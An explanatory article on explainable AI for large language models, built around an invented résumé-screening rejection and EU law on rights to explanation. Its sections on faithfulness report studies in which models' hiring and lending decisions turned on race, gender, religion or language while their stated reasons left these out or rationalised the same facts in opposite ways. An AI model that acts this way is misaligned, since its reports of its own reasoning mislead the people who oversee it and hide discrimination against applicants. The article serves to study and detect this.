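# Explaining the outputs of very large AI models: why the weights do not explain them, and whether a second AI can

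## What it means to explain one output of a large model

A large language model is a computer program that takes a text and continues it, one fragment at a time. Billions of numbers inside the program determine its output. Training adjusts these numbers automatically, over and over, until the program predicts existing text well. Anyone with a copy of the model can look up every number, but nobody can tell by reading them why the model gave a particular answer to a particular question. The research field that tries to explain such answers is called explainable AI, or XAI.

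Research on explaining AI outputs is older than large models. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) cites MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s that already had an explanation component. Many current methods use a second algorithm to explain the first, for instance by fitting a simpler model (a surrogate) to its outputs. Because the explanation then comes from a different system than the output does, it can convince a person without being true of the model. Whether an explanation of a very large model can be both true and useful to people is an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on who is asking for the explanation.

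### From a résumé to a "No"

Suppose an employer uses a language model to screen job applications. The employer's software sends the model a short instruction, the job description, a résumé and the question of whether to invite the candidate to an interview. For one applicant, a man with eight years' experience in warehouse logistics, the model answers "No" and gives the reason that he has too little experience leading a team. This case is invented, but researchers have run many similar tests.

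To turn the text into numbers, software first cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The list for Meta's Llama 3 models has 128,000 entries, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The smallest of the three models has eight billion stored numbers, including a row of 4,096 for each token on the list. The computation starts by looking up the row for each token in the application.

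The rows then pass through 32 layers, one after another. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each layer as making two additions to a row. First, an operation called attention combines numbers from the rows of the current and earlier tokens, in proportions it computes afresh for each text, and adds the result to the row. The row for the last word of the question can therefore come to hold information about "eight years" from much earlier in the text. A feed-forward block then transforms the row by itself and adds that result too. If *x* is the row entering the layer, the row leaving it is *x* + *A* + *F*, where *A* comes from attention and *F* is what the feed-forward block computes from *x* + *A*.

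After the last layer, a final table converts the row of the last token into 128,000 scores, one for each token that could come next. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities: it raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides by the sum of all the results. If "No" scores 2 points more than "Yes", then "No" is *e*², or about 7.4, times as probable. The software draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the computation for the next one. (Because of the draw, the same résumé can get a different answer on another run.)

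The tables are the model's weights, also called parameters. Training fixed them, and they are the same for every applicant. The rows passing through the layers are activations, which exist only for this one application. If we count only the row at the end of each layer, the model computes 32 × 4,096, or 131,072, activations per token, which is about 131 million for an application of 1,000 tokens. If the "No" has a reason that can be stated in one sentence, that reason is somewhere in this computation.

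### Who wants the reason, and for what

According to *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), developers want explanations to debug a model, decision-makers want them to judge how far to trust it, and people it affects want them to contest the result or seek a remedy.

The rejected applicant belongs to this last group, and he may be asking either of two questions. Martens and colleagues distinguish "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy", and the same distinction applies to jobs. Advice on what logistics firms look for in a manager might help him with his next application, but it won't help him contest this rejection, because the model may have computed its "No" from something else.

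The employer needs a way to check the model because staff who work with one tend to accept its recommendations. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which 528 people screened résumés alongside a simulated AI with racial preferences. They followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time, even when the bias was moderate.

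An engineer repairing the model needs something more technical, such as which activations were involved in the fault. An auditor has the hardest job, because the cause may be something nobody has thought to ask about. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated part of this search. They used one language model to propose factors that might sway a decision, then varied each factor in the inputs to seven other models. In the hiring test, stronger Spanish raised QwQ-32B's acceptance rate by 4 percentage points, though the model usually did not cite it as a reason. Earlier manual studies had not looked for this effect of Spanish proficiency.

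*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) found through interviews that explanations of single outputs went overwhelmingly to engineers and data scientists, who used them to audit models before release. *Information That Matters* (2024) reported that explanations still rarely met the needs of the people affected by a model's decisions.

All of these people may also want to know how the model behaves in general. Researchers call an account of this a global explanation, and an account of one output a local explanation. Hiring shows why the two should not be confused. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models applications that differed only in signals of race or gender. Once the prompts included realistic details, such as the company's name and a description of its culture, interview rates differed by up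 to 12%, in favour of Black over White candidates and of women over men. Other tests give more mixed results. Of the thirteen models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), ten favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 percentage points, two showed no gap, and GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points.

That last figure is a net result. In 1,750 pairs of applications, GPT-3.5-turbo accepted the man and rejected the otherwise identical woman, and in 827 pairs it did the reverse. Some of those differences may be noise. Even so, a rejected man's sex may have counted against him although the model favoured men overall, and he would need an explanation of his own case to find out.

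### Faithful, plausible, usable

An explanation of a model's output is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at that output. Earlier work had often mixed up these two properties, which Jacovi and Goldberg separate in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who relies on a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the reasons that come with it.

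Usefulness is a separate matter. An explanation is useful if it is short and clear enough for a given person to act on, whether to contest a decision, correct it, predict the next one or repair the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) calls this utility, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) calls it actionability.

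An explanation of the rejected application can have any one of these properties and lack the other two. Suppose the model answers "Yes" on every run when the first name on the same résumé is changed to a woman's. The applicant receives a letter saying that his profile was not the closest match for the role. This explanation is plausible, but it is untrue of what the model computed and too vague for him to act on.

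The additions inside the layers provide an explanation that is only faithful. Every component adds its result to the row, so Ferrando and colleagues can write a token's final score as a sum of one contribution from each component. The small Llama model has 32 layers with 32 attention units each, so the score for "No" is a sum of 1,024 attention terms, 32 feed-forward terms and one term for the token the model started from (leaving aside a rescaling step). A printout of all 1,057 terms would be correct, but it would not convince the applicant or help him.

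Jacovi and Goldberg invented a case of an explanation that is only usable. Suppose software highlights the words in the résumé on which the model's answer supposedly depended. By design, it highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. When the model wrongly rejects an application, the employer sees highlighted commas. The commas did not cause the rejection, and nobody would believe they did. But an employer who has seen this a few times will take the commas as a cue to reread the résumé, and will make better decisions. So better decisions by the user are not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

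Herrewijnen and colleagues hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. The comma example is in tension with this claim, as is, to a lesser degree, their own view that the reasons models give for themselves can be "questionably faithful" and still highly actionable. Whether an explanation is safe to act on depends largely on the action. The highlighted commas are good enough for deciding which applications to reread, but an engineer who tried to repair the model by changing how it handles commas would be wasting his time.

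The model's own explanation, that the applicant has too little experience leading a team, is plausible and looks usable, since he could send in a longer account of the teams he has led. But in tests by Karvonen and Marks, such explanations left out the factor that mattered. They took 63 résumés on which the decision of Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, flipped with the applicant's race or gender, and the model's written reasoning never mentioned either. Arcuschin and colleagues give an example from lending in which the same model received two applications with identical finances that differed only in one sentence about religious affiliation. The model rejected one and approved the other. Its reasoning treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in the rejection and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the approval. Models do sometimes cite such a factor. Religion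 came up in 12.4% of the responses where the loan decision flipped, and for many other pairings of model and factor, the model cited the factor too often for its influence to count as hidden. But a reader with a single rejection letter cannot tell whether its explanation leaves out the factor that mattered.

"With a woman's first name, the answer would have been Yes" is a much better explanation. It is true, and the applicant can take it to a lawyer. It would not satisfy the engineer, who still doesn't know where in the model the name has its effect. A true explanation can still be selective. Perhaps five more years of experience would also have changed the answer to "Yes", and the employer mentions only that. Martens and colleagues call such an explanation cherry-picked. In their example, a bank cites a woman's income and job tenure but doesn't tell her that the system would have approved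 a man.

In research on hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up, "faithfulness" often means that an output agrees with the input text. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that many researchers confuse this with faithfulness to the model's own computation. A summary of the résumé could be faithful to the text and still not help explain the "No".

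### Testing for faithfulness without an answer key

Plausibility is fairly easy to measure by asking people, but faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody has a list of the model's true reasons to check an explanation against. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judges cannot solve this problem, because if they understood the model well enough to grade the explanation, they would not need it. Asking a recruiter for the correct reason does not work either, since the recruiter can only say why a recruiter would give that answer, and the model may have reached it differently.

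They also doubt that explanations can be divided strictly into faithful and unfaithful. An explanation is shorter than the computation it describes, so it leaves something out and will be wrong for some input. They would rather researchers ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and type of input.

Every test of faithfulness is therefore indirect. Four recur in the literature:

- Give an observer the explanation, change the input, and see whether the observer can predict the model's new answer, a property that *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists as counterfactual simulatability.
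- Intervene on the model by altering the activations that supposedly caused the output, as Karvonen and Marks did when they neutralised the activation patterns associated with race and gender and saw the gap in interview rates fall below 2.5%.
- Plant a known fact by training a model to have a hidden trait, and see whether the explanation method brings it to light, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes for a version of the model Claude Haiku 3.5.
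- Rebuild the activations: one model (a verbalizer) describes them in words, a second model tries to reconstruct the numbers from the words alone, and a close match counts in favour of the description.

Changing the input is the easiest of these methods, since it needs no access to the inside of the model, but Herrewijnen and colleagues have collected its weaknesses. The same input can produce different answers on different runs, so a single changed decision is weak evidence that the edit caused it. Removing a comma can also change an answer, so it is hard to tell whether an edit to the résumé changed the decision because of its meaning or its form. Models also sometimes keep answering when the relevant words are gone. For example, they still label a review as positive or negative after researchers have deleted every word that expresses a feeling.

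Tests that change one thing at a time can also mislead because, as Jacovi and Goldberg found, many of them assume that the parts of an input contribute independently. Suppose the applicant has a gap in his employment history and no degree, and the model would answer "No" for either reason. If we fill only the gap or add only the degree, the answer is still "No". Each test suggests that the detail it changed made no difference, even though the two details together account for the rejection.

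The measures also do not agree with one another. Sun trained models to score better on one measure of faithfulness for written reasoning, but their scores on the other measures did not consistently improve. She concludes that the existing measures capture different facets of faithfulness and that researchers should use several together.

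## Printing out the weights of an eight-billion-parameter model

If the employer in the hiring example used Meta's small Llama 3 model, whose weights anyone can download, the rejected applicant's lawyer could print all eight billion of them. At 5,000 numbers a page, the printout would fill 1.6 million pages, and someone reading one number per second, day and night, would need about 250 years to finish.

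Repeating the model's calculation by hand would take even longer. For each token, the software multiplies nearly every weight by an activation and adds the product to a running total. That makes two operations per weight, or some 16 billion for a single token. (The true figure differs a little, because the software only looks up a row in the token table, and attention also multiplies activations with one another.)

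A computer can search 1.6 million pages quickly, so length is not the main problem. The printout would not explain the rejection even if the whole model fitted on one page.

### One printout for every applicant

The weights are the same for every applicant, so the printout alone cannot show why the model rejected this man and invited someone else.

The printout also does not show which weights mattered in his case. The feed-forward blocks consist of hidden units, also called neurons, which multiply the incoming activations by weights, add the products and pass on a result. Take a unit with two weights, 1 and −1. If the two incoming activations are both 3, the products cancel and the unit contributes nothing. If they are 5 and 3, it contributes 2. The printed weights are the same in both cases. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, give this kind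 of cancellation as one reason why networks appear not to use all their weights on every input. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, add that a table of weights can be split into parts in many ways, and that the weights alone do not show which of those parts the model uses on real text.

The printout is better suited to questions about the model in general, such as whether it tends to favour women, because all its decisions come from the same weights. But even to answer those, the lawyer would need to know what the numbers stand for.

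### Numbers without labels

Consider a toy layer with two hidden units that turns years of experience, *x*, into a score. Each unit multiplies *x* by a weight, adds a constant and replaces a negative result with zero. A second weight then determines how much the unit counts towards the score:

score = 2 · max(0, *x* − 3) − 1 · max(0, 2*x* − 10)

A printout of this layer has three numbers for each unit: 1, −3, 2 and then 2, −10, −1. For someone with eight years' experience, the units contribute 10 and −6, so the score is 4. If the units are listed in the opposite order, the printout becomes 2, −10, −1, 1, −3, 2. The number in every position is different, but the score is still −6 + 10 = 4. Reordering the units doesn't change the score for any *x*, because the order of the terms in a sum does not matter.

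*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives a formula for the number of ways to reorder the units in a layer of any width without changing the function the network computes. Ten units have 3,628,800 possible orders, and large models have thousands of units per layer. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) therefore groups parameter settings into classes whose members all compute the same function.

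Even the size of a weight can be arbitrary. If we multiply the first unit's 1 and −3 by ten and divide its 2 by ten, it contributes 0.2 × 50, which is 10 as before. This doesn't work for every design, because it depends on how the units treat negative results. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) reports that reordering also works in the feed-forward layers of transformers, and describes how to rotate the rows passing between layers. Rotation replaces each number in a row with a mixture of the row's numbers. We can adjust the weights to keep the output the same, so the 200th number in a row has no fixed meaning either.

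The lawyer has only one of these printouts, and she could still label it by running the model on many texts, noting when a particular unit is active and writing the result in the margin. But she would have to run the model to get the labels, because the position and size of the printed numbers don't supply them.

### Several concepts in one unit

Labelling the units one at a time doesn't work well. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) write that a language model's units are typically polysemantic, meaning that each performs several seemingly unrelated functions. A likely cause is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over several of them. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, call this a hypothesis and credit it to Elhage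 and colleagues (2022).

A layer can represent more concepts than it has units. For example, a layer with two units can represent warehouses, violins and Portugal with the activation pairs (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point in directions 120 degrees apart. To test for a concept, a later layer multiplies each current activation by the matching number in that concept's pair and adds the two products. A text about warehouses gives 1 for warehouses and −0.5 for the other two concepts, and once the layer replaces negative results with zero, only the result for warehouses remains. If a text mentions both warehouses and violins, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the tests for those two concepts each give only about 0.5. The method therefore works as long as the concepts seldom occur together, but the first unit helps represent all three, so no single label fits it.

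Individual weights are hard to label. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short rule describing those places, for example that they follow verbs of speaking. To pass, the rule had to account for at least three quarters of the weight's effect on text not used to write it, and it could not apply everywhere. In Pythia-70m, an ordinary model with about 70 million weights, 0.4% of the sampled weights passed reliably. In another ordinary model, trained on simple stories, 1.5% did. These rules describe when a weight matters but do not explain what it does.

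### The complete record of one computation

Besides the weights, the lawyer could ask for every number the model computed while processing this application. If the application is 1,000 tokens long, the model performs about 16 trillion operations, and their results would fill 3.2 billion pages.

This record is completely faithful, since anyone who repeats the calculations will get the same scores for "Yes" and "No". *Explaining Explanations* (2018) considers an explanation more complete when it lets people anticipate a system's behavior in more situations, and it calls the disclosure of all operations and parameters "a perfectly complete explanation". By that standard the record does very well, because the lawyer can put a woman's first name on the résumé, recompute everything and find out exactly what the model would have answered. But this only runs the model again, and she could have got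 the same useful answer without the printout.

*Explaining Explanations* concludes that the hard part is making an explanation both complete and understandable, and recommends judging methods by how they trade one for the other. The full record is at the complete end of that trade-off. Like the sum of 1,057 terms, it is faithful but nobody can use it, and it is far larger.

David Bau, who studies the inside of neural networks at Northeastern University, described the same situation in an interview with Yascha Mounk, *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*. Neuroscientists may need five years to look at a handful of neurons, whereas computer scientists can read billions of signals from a model within minutes, which he calls "an embarrassment of data". To sort through it, he would ask what information the activations contain and which of it the model uses. The rejected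 man's first name is in his résumé, so the activations very probably encode his sex, but that does not show that it affected the answer. To find out, someone has to alter those activations and see whether the answer changes, as Karvonen and Marks did.

### Networks whose weights people have decoded

Weights can still be read in principle. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by 113, much as a clock does with 12. The network had learned in training to turn each number into angles and combine them using the identity cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*. But it performs a single task, and mathematicians already knew the right answers and how to describe them, neither of which is true of a résumé screener.

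Bushnaq and colleagues decoded parts of a real language model with only 67 million weights and four layers. They split each table of weights into a sum of simple pieces. Each piece is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers, so it responds to one pattern in the incoming activations and adds one pattern to the outgoing ones. An automatic procedure adjusted the pieces until only a few were necessary for any given input. It also removed the supposedly unnecessary pieces, in whatever combination did the most damage, and required the output to stay about the same. Two of the resulting pieces together detect the word "it" with a verb such as "is". The researchers also edited by hand the part of the model involved in predicting emotions.

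It is unclear how far this approach will scale. Cao and colleagues applied a related method to Qwen-3-8B, a model about as large as the small Llama, but they split only one table in one layer, into 36,864 pieces. On the smaller Gemma-2-2B, they compared their pieces with those from the earlier method. A language model was given five snippets of text, four of which activated the same piece, and had to find the odd one out. It succeeded 62% of the time with the new pieces and 20% with the old ones, which is no better than guessing. This is Cao and colleagues' own comparison, and the inventors of the older method might have got better results with it. The new method's advantage comes partly from using the model's activations to decide how to split the weights, so it needs more than a printout of the weights.

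Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained models to have weights that are easier to follow. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each table to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each unit has few connections. They trained these models on Python code and looked for the smallest part of a model, called a circuit, that could still perform a simple task. Across 20 tasks, the circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

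One task is to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. The circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first feed-forward block, one unit is active for any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. In a later layer, attention uses the first unit to locate the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text, where it determines which mark comes next. This explanation is faithful, and a person can follow all of it.

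The researchers used another circuit to predict a mistake. The model tracks nested lists by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. A long list should therefore dilute the average and cause the model to close too few brackets. Long lists did cause this mistake, both in this model and in ordinary models of similar ability.

The researchers interpreted three circuits by hand, which took about a day each, and they had chosen these three because they looked simple. Even in sparse models, most individual weights remain hard to label. In a model by Gao and colleagues, 15% of the nonzero weights passed Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's test, and in another sparse model 9.6% did. Sparse models are also very inefficient to train and run. Gao and colleagues doubt that they will ever match the most capable models, and had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions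 of nonzero weights. Their attempts to use a sparse model to interpret an existing ordinary one are preliminary, so sparse models so far offer little help to an employer who has bought an ordinary model.

### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in March 2025, do apply to ordinary models. An attribution graph is a diagram of the main steps by which a model arrived at one token, so it addresses the applicant's question about a single output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain the method, and Lindsey and colleagues apply it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. One of their prompts is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The procedure has six steps:

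1. Train a substitute for the feed-forward blocks. For Claude 3.5 Haiku it had 30 million units, called features. Training pushes the substitute to reproduce the blocks' outputs with only a few features active at a time, and many of the features then correspond to a recognisable concept.
2. Build a version of the model for this one prompt. The substitute replaces the feed-forward blocks, the proportions in which attention combines tokens stay as they were in the original run, and correction terms make up for the substitute's errors. The output now matches the original exactly.
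3. Draw arrows between the active features. The strength of an arrow is *a* × *w*, where *a* is the activation of the feature it starts from and *w* is the strength of the connection on this prompt. The arrows arriving at a feature add up to its total input.
4. Prune the graph, since even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes while reducing the share of the behaviour explained by only 20%.
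5. Label the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, and group those with similar roles. In the Dallas graph, one path runs from "Dallas" to "Texas" and on to "say Austin".
6. Test the graph on the original model. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

The test on the original model is necessary because the earlier steps describe only the substitute. The correction terms guarantee the exact match in the second step, so that match proves little. Without those terms, the best substitute for a smaller, 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues also altered features in both versions and compared the effects. These were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew with each further layer.

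Keeping attention fixed also limits what the graph can show. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows "(b)", but it did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, because that happened through attention. The graph of a hiring decision could have the same gap. It might show that information about "eight years" reached the final token, but not why attention selected that phrase over another.

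Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Anthropic estimated that each graph took a few hours of work for prompts of only tens of words, and expected longer texts to require better methods and perhaps help from AI. A job application of 1,000 tokens is much longer than those prompts.

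Some of this help now exists. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for popular models with public weights, and other researchers have since worked on automating the grouping of features. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes one way to reduce the human labour. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, use GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, for the job. They estimate that a researcher needs one to two hours per graph to do it by hand, while the automatic method costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for a denser one. When they gave Gemma-2-2B 100 questions like the one about Dallas, the automatic labels included the intermediate state or country for 97 of them.

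In that test, Patel and colleagues knew which step to look for. They also tried the method without knowing this, on 1,000 graphs for Wikipedia snippets. A second language model picked out the ten most promising graphs, and the researchers found two interesting. In one, the snippet described a highway that "begins to follow the North", and features for rivers were active although the snippet had not mentioned water. The model's next word was "Fork", and when the researchers let it continue, it wrote "of the Flathead River".

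## The refused phone contract: what the EU's top court required of an explanation

If the rejected applicant lives in the European Union, his lawyer can also demand an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when software alone makes an important decision about them. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled on what this information has to contain. The case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, was about a mobile phone contract that would have cost €10 a month.

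An Austrian phone operator refused a phone contract to a woman whom court papers call CK, based on an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, a company that sells credit assessments. CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind the check. The company went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret and that it did not have to tell her any more than it already had.

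The company had given CK little information, and it was vague. It told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that indicated very good credit standing, although the check behind the refusal had rated her unable to pay even €10 a month, so the score apparently described a different result from the one the operator had used.

In 2019 a federal court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law. The City of Vienna was responsible for enforcing the decision but refused, saying that the company had told CK enough, even though it had sent her nothing new. She sued the city, and a Vienna court then had to decide exactly what the company was required to tell her.

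The court appointed an expert, who said that Dun & Bradstreet should hand over the data about CK that it had used (such as her date of birth, address and sex), the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. To let her check all this, it should also provide a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court thought that nobody could verify the company's account with less, and it asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR requires.

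### What the Court required

The Court of Justice held that CK can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach the result. The company must give the explanation in a concise and intelligible form.

The Court derived this from the purpose of the law. Under the GDPR, a person can ask for a human to step in, give her point of view and contest the decision, and she cannot do this properly without knowing the reasons. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the GDPR's right to "an explanation of the decision reached" appears in Recital 71, part of its preamble. The Court nevertheless found a "genuine right to an explanation" in Article 15, which is binding.

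A company does not satisfy this right by sending the customer a complex formula or a detailed description of every step. A printout of a model's weights or of its whole computation would therefore not be enough, even if it were accurate. The company also cannot refuse to explain its system because it is too complicated. It must tell the person at least which of her data it used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "how they have been used", but the release is not binding. If the Vienna court confirms that there were two different results, Dun & Bradstreet must explain the difference to CK.

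For credit scoring, the Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer to what extent different data would have changed the result. It left the Vienna court to decide whether this would be enough in CK's case.

The Vienna court had also worried that a company could make up an explanation. The Court of Justice replied that people have a right to check whether the personal data behind a decision are correct, but it did not require that they be able to check whether the explanation is true. CK had reason to be suspicious because her very good score did not fit the refusal. If the company had sent her a false explanation that did fit, she probably could not have known it was false.

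### Who decides about trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet cannot refuse an explanation simply by calling its method a trade secret. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had generally ruled out access where it would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because the authority or court must weigh each case individually.

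The customer may still see only part of the information, but she should not be left with none. This procedure might also help detect false explanations, since a judge who has the formula can compare it with what the company told the customer. In March 2025 Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for financial service providers to alert its members to the judgment.

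### Two true explanations of one refusal

A counterfactual explanation describes how different data would have changed the result. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed such explanations for automated decisions under the GDPR, to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a different one in future. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) reports that some critics reject a general right to explanation because it would demand more transparency than service industries, public policy or even good science provide. Counterfactual explanations appear to avoid some of this criticism, because a company can produce them by running its system on altered data, without disclosing how the system works inside.

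To find one, a computer searches for altered data *x*′ that would have led to the desired result but differ as little as possible from the person's real data *x*. Wachter and colleagues express this as minimising

λ · (*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

where *f* is the scoring system, *y*′ is the score the person needed and *d* measures the distance between the altered and the real data. The first term grows as the altered data miss the needed score by more. The number λ sets how much a miss counts, and the search raises it until the miss is small enough.

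Suppose a phone company computes a score as 0.5 × income in thousands of euros − 2 × late payments, and accepts customers who score at least 13. A customer with an income of €30,000 and two late payments scores 15 − 4 = 11, so the company refuses her. The search changes only her income, by *d* thousand euros. At €32,000 (*d* = 2), her score would be 12, which misses by 1, so the formula gives λ + 2. At €34,000 (*d* = 4), her score would be exactly 13, so the formula gives 4. If λ is 1, the search returns €32,000 because 3 is lower than 4, but the company would still refuse her at that income. If λ is 10, €34,000 is the better of the two because 4 is lower than 12. As λ grows further, the income the search returns approaches €34,000.

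One late payment fewer would also have been enough, since 15 − 2 = 13. The company can truthfully tell her either that she needed €4,000 more income or that she needed one late payment fewer. The formula does not determine which change is smaller, so somebody has to decide how many euros are equivalent to one late payment. If €1,000 is equivalent, the late payment is the smaller change, at 1 unit compared with 4 for the income. If €10,000 is equivalent, the income is the smaller change, at 0.4 units compared with 1 for the late payment.

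Which explanation the company gives can matter a great deal to the customer. If she has paid late only once and the second late payment in her file is a mistake, the explanation about late payments would alert her to the error and let her contest the refusal, but the explanation about income would not. The company could choose whichever explanation suits it best. Either explanation alone also seems to fall short of what the Court required, because it mentions only one of the two kinds of data the company used.

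The company may not want to give both explanations. If the customer knows that the score is a weighted sum, she can use the two together to work out that people without late payments need €26,000 to get a contract, and that each late payment raises this by €4,000. So even counterfactual explanations can reveal a trade secret if the company gives enough of them.

People may also read too much into a counterfactual explanation. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes a loan applicant who takes two years to raise her income as a bank's explanation calls for. She assumes that the explanation still holds, although she is now two years older. It would hold in the phone example, where the formula doesn't include age, but a more complex system might refuse her again because of the combination of her new income and new age. The paper therefore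 proposes attaching a card to each explanation, listing the conclusions that the person can safely draw from it for that system.

### When the decision comes from a language model

The case concerned a credit score, not a model with billions of weights. The Vienna court's expert assumed there was a formula with a value for each factor, and that Dun & Bradstreet could disclose it if required. An employer who screens résumés with a language model has nothing comparable to disclose, because he doesn't know the "principles actually applied" either. The model's complexity does not excuse him from explaining, but the Court did not have to decide whether a counterfactual explanation would be enough in such a case.

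*Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) adapts the method to the prompts given to generative models. A text can be changed in many more ways than two numbers can. If an application has 1,000 tokens, and each can be replaced with any of about 128,000 others, there are 128 million ways to change one token and about 8 quadrillion ways to change two. Nobody can try them all, and a great many may turn the "No" into a "Yes".

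It is also much less clear what counts as the smallest change. Deleting a comma and changing "eight years" to "eighteen years" are both tiny edits, but only the second would matter to a recruiter. The second edit may also make the résumé contradict itself, because eighteen years of experience would no longer fit the job dates.

A language model's answer also depends on a random draw, unlike the result of the phone company's formula. Suppose the probability of a "Yes" is 40% for the original résumé and 60% for an edited one. If the employer tries each version once, he has a 36% chance (0.6 × 0.6) of getting a "No" for the original and a "Yes" for the edited version. If the edit made no difference, he would still have a 24% chance (0.6 × 0.4) of getting the same result. He therefore has to run both versions many times to find that the edit would have raised the applicant's chances from 40%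 to 60%, an explanation that is harder to use in a legal challenge than "the answer would have been Yes".

The employer could avoid the draw by having the software always choose the more probable answer. But then an edit that raises the probability of a "Yes" from 49% to 51% would change the decision, while one that raises it from 5% to 45% would not. A search for edits that change the decision would miss the second edit, although it has a far larger effect on the model.

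Some of the edits that change the answer to "Yes" will be ones the applicant cannot make, such as changing his sex or age. They won't help with his next application, but they may be the best evidence he can get for contesting this one. An employer would have to exclude these edits to help applicants improve, but include them to be open about discrimination. Other edits are trivial. If changing "helped run a team" to "ran a team" produces a "Yes", he has learned that the wording affects the model's output, but not whether he is qualified for the job.

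### Article 86 of the AI Act

The right that CK relied on applies only when software makes the decision alone. The GDPR's preamble gives "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example. If a recruiter looks at the model's "No" and then rejects the applicant herself, the employer can argue that this right does not apply.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers such cases. It applies when a company or authority bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system. High-risk uses include analysing CVs and assessing loan applications, according to Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025). The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the company or authority for "clear and meaningful explanations"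 of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* page.

This could be less than CK won. The employer might explain that the model sorted the applications and that a recruiter read only those for which it answered "Yes". That would accurately describe the model's role, but the applicant still wouldn't know why the model answered "No" in his case. Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR will probably remain the main route for fully automated decisions.

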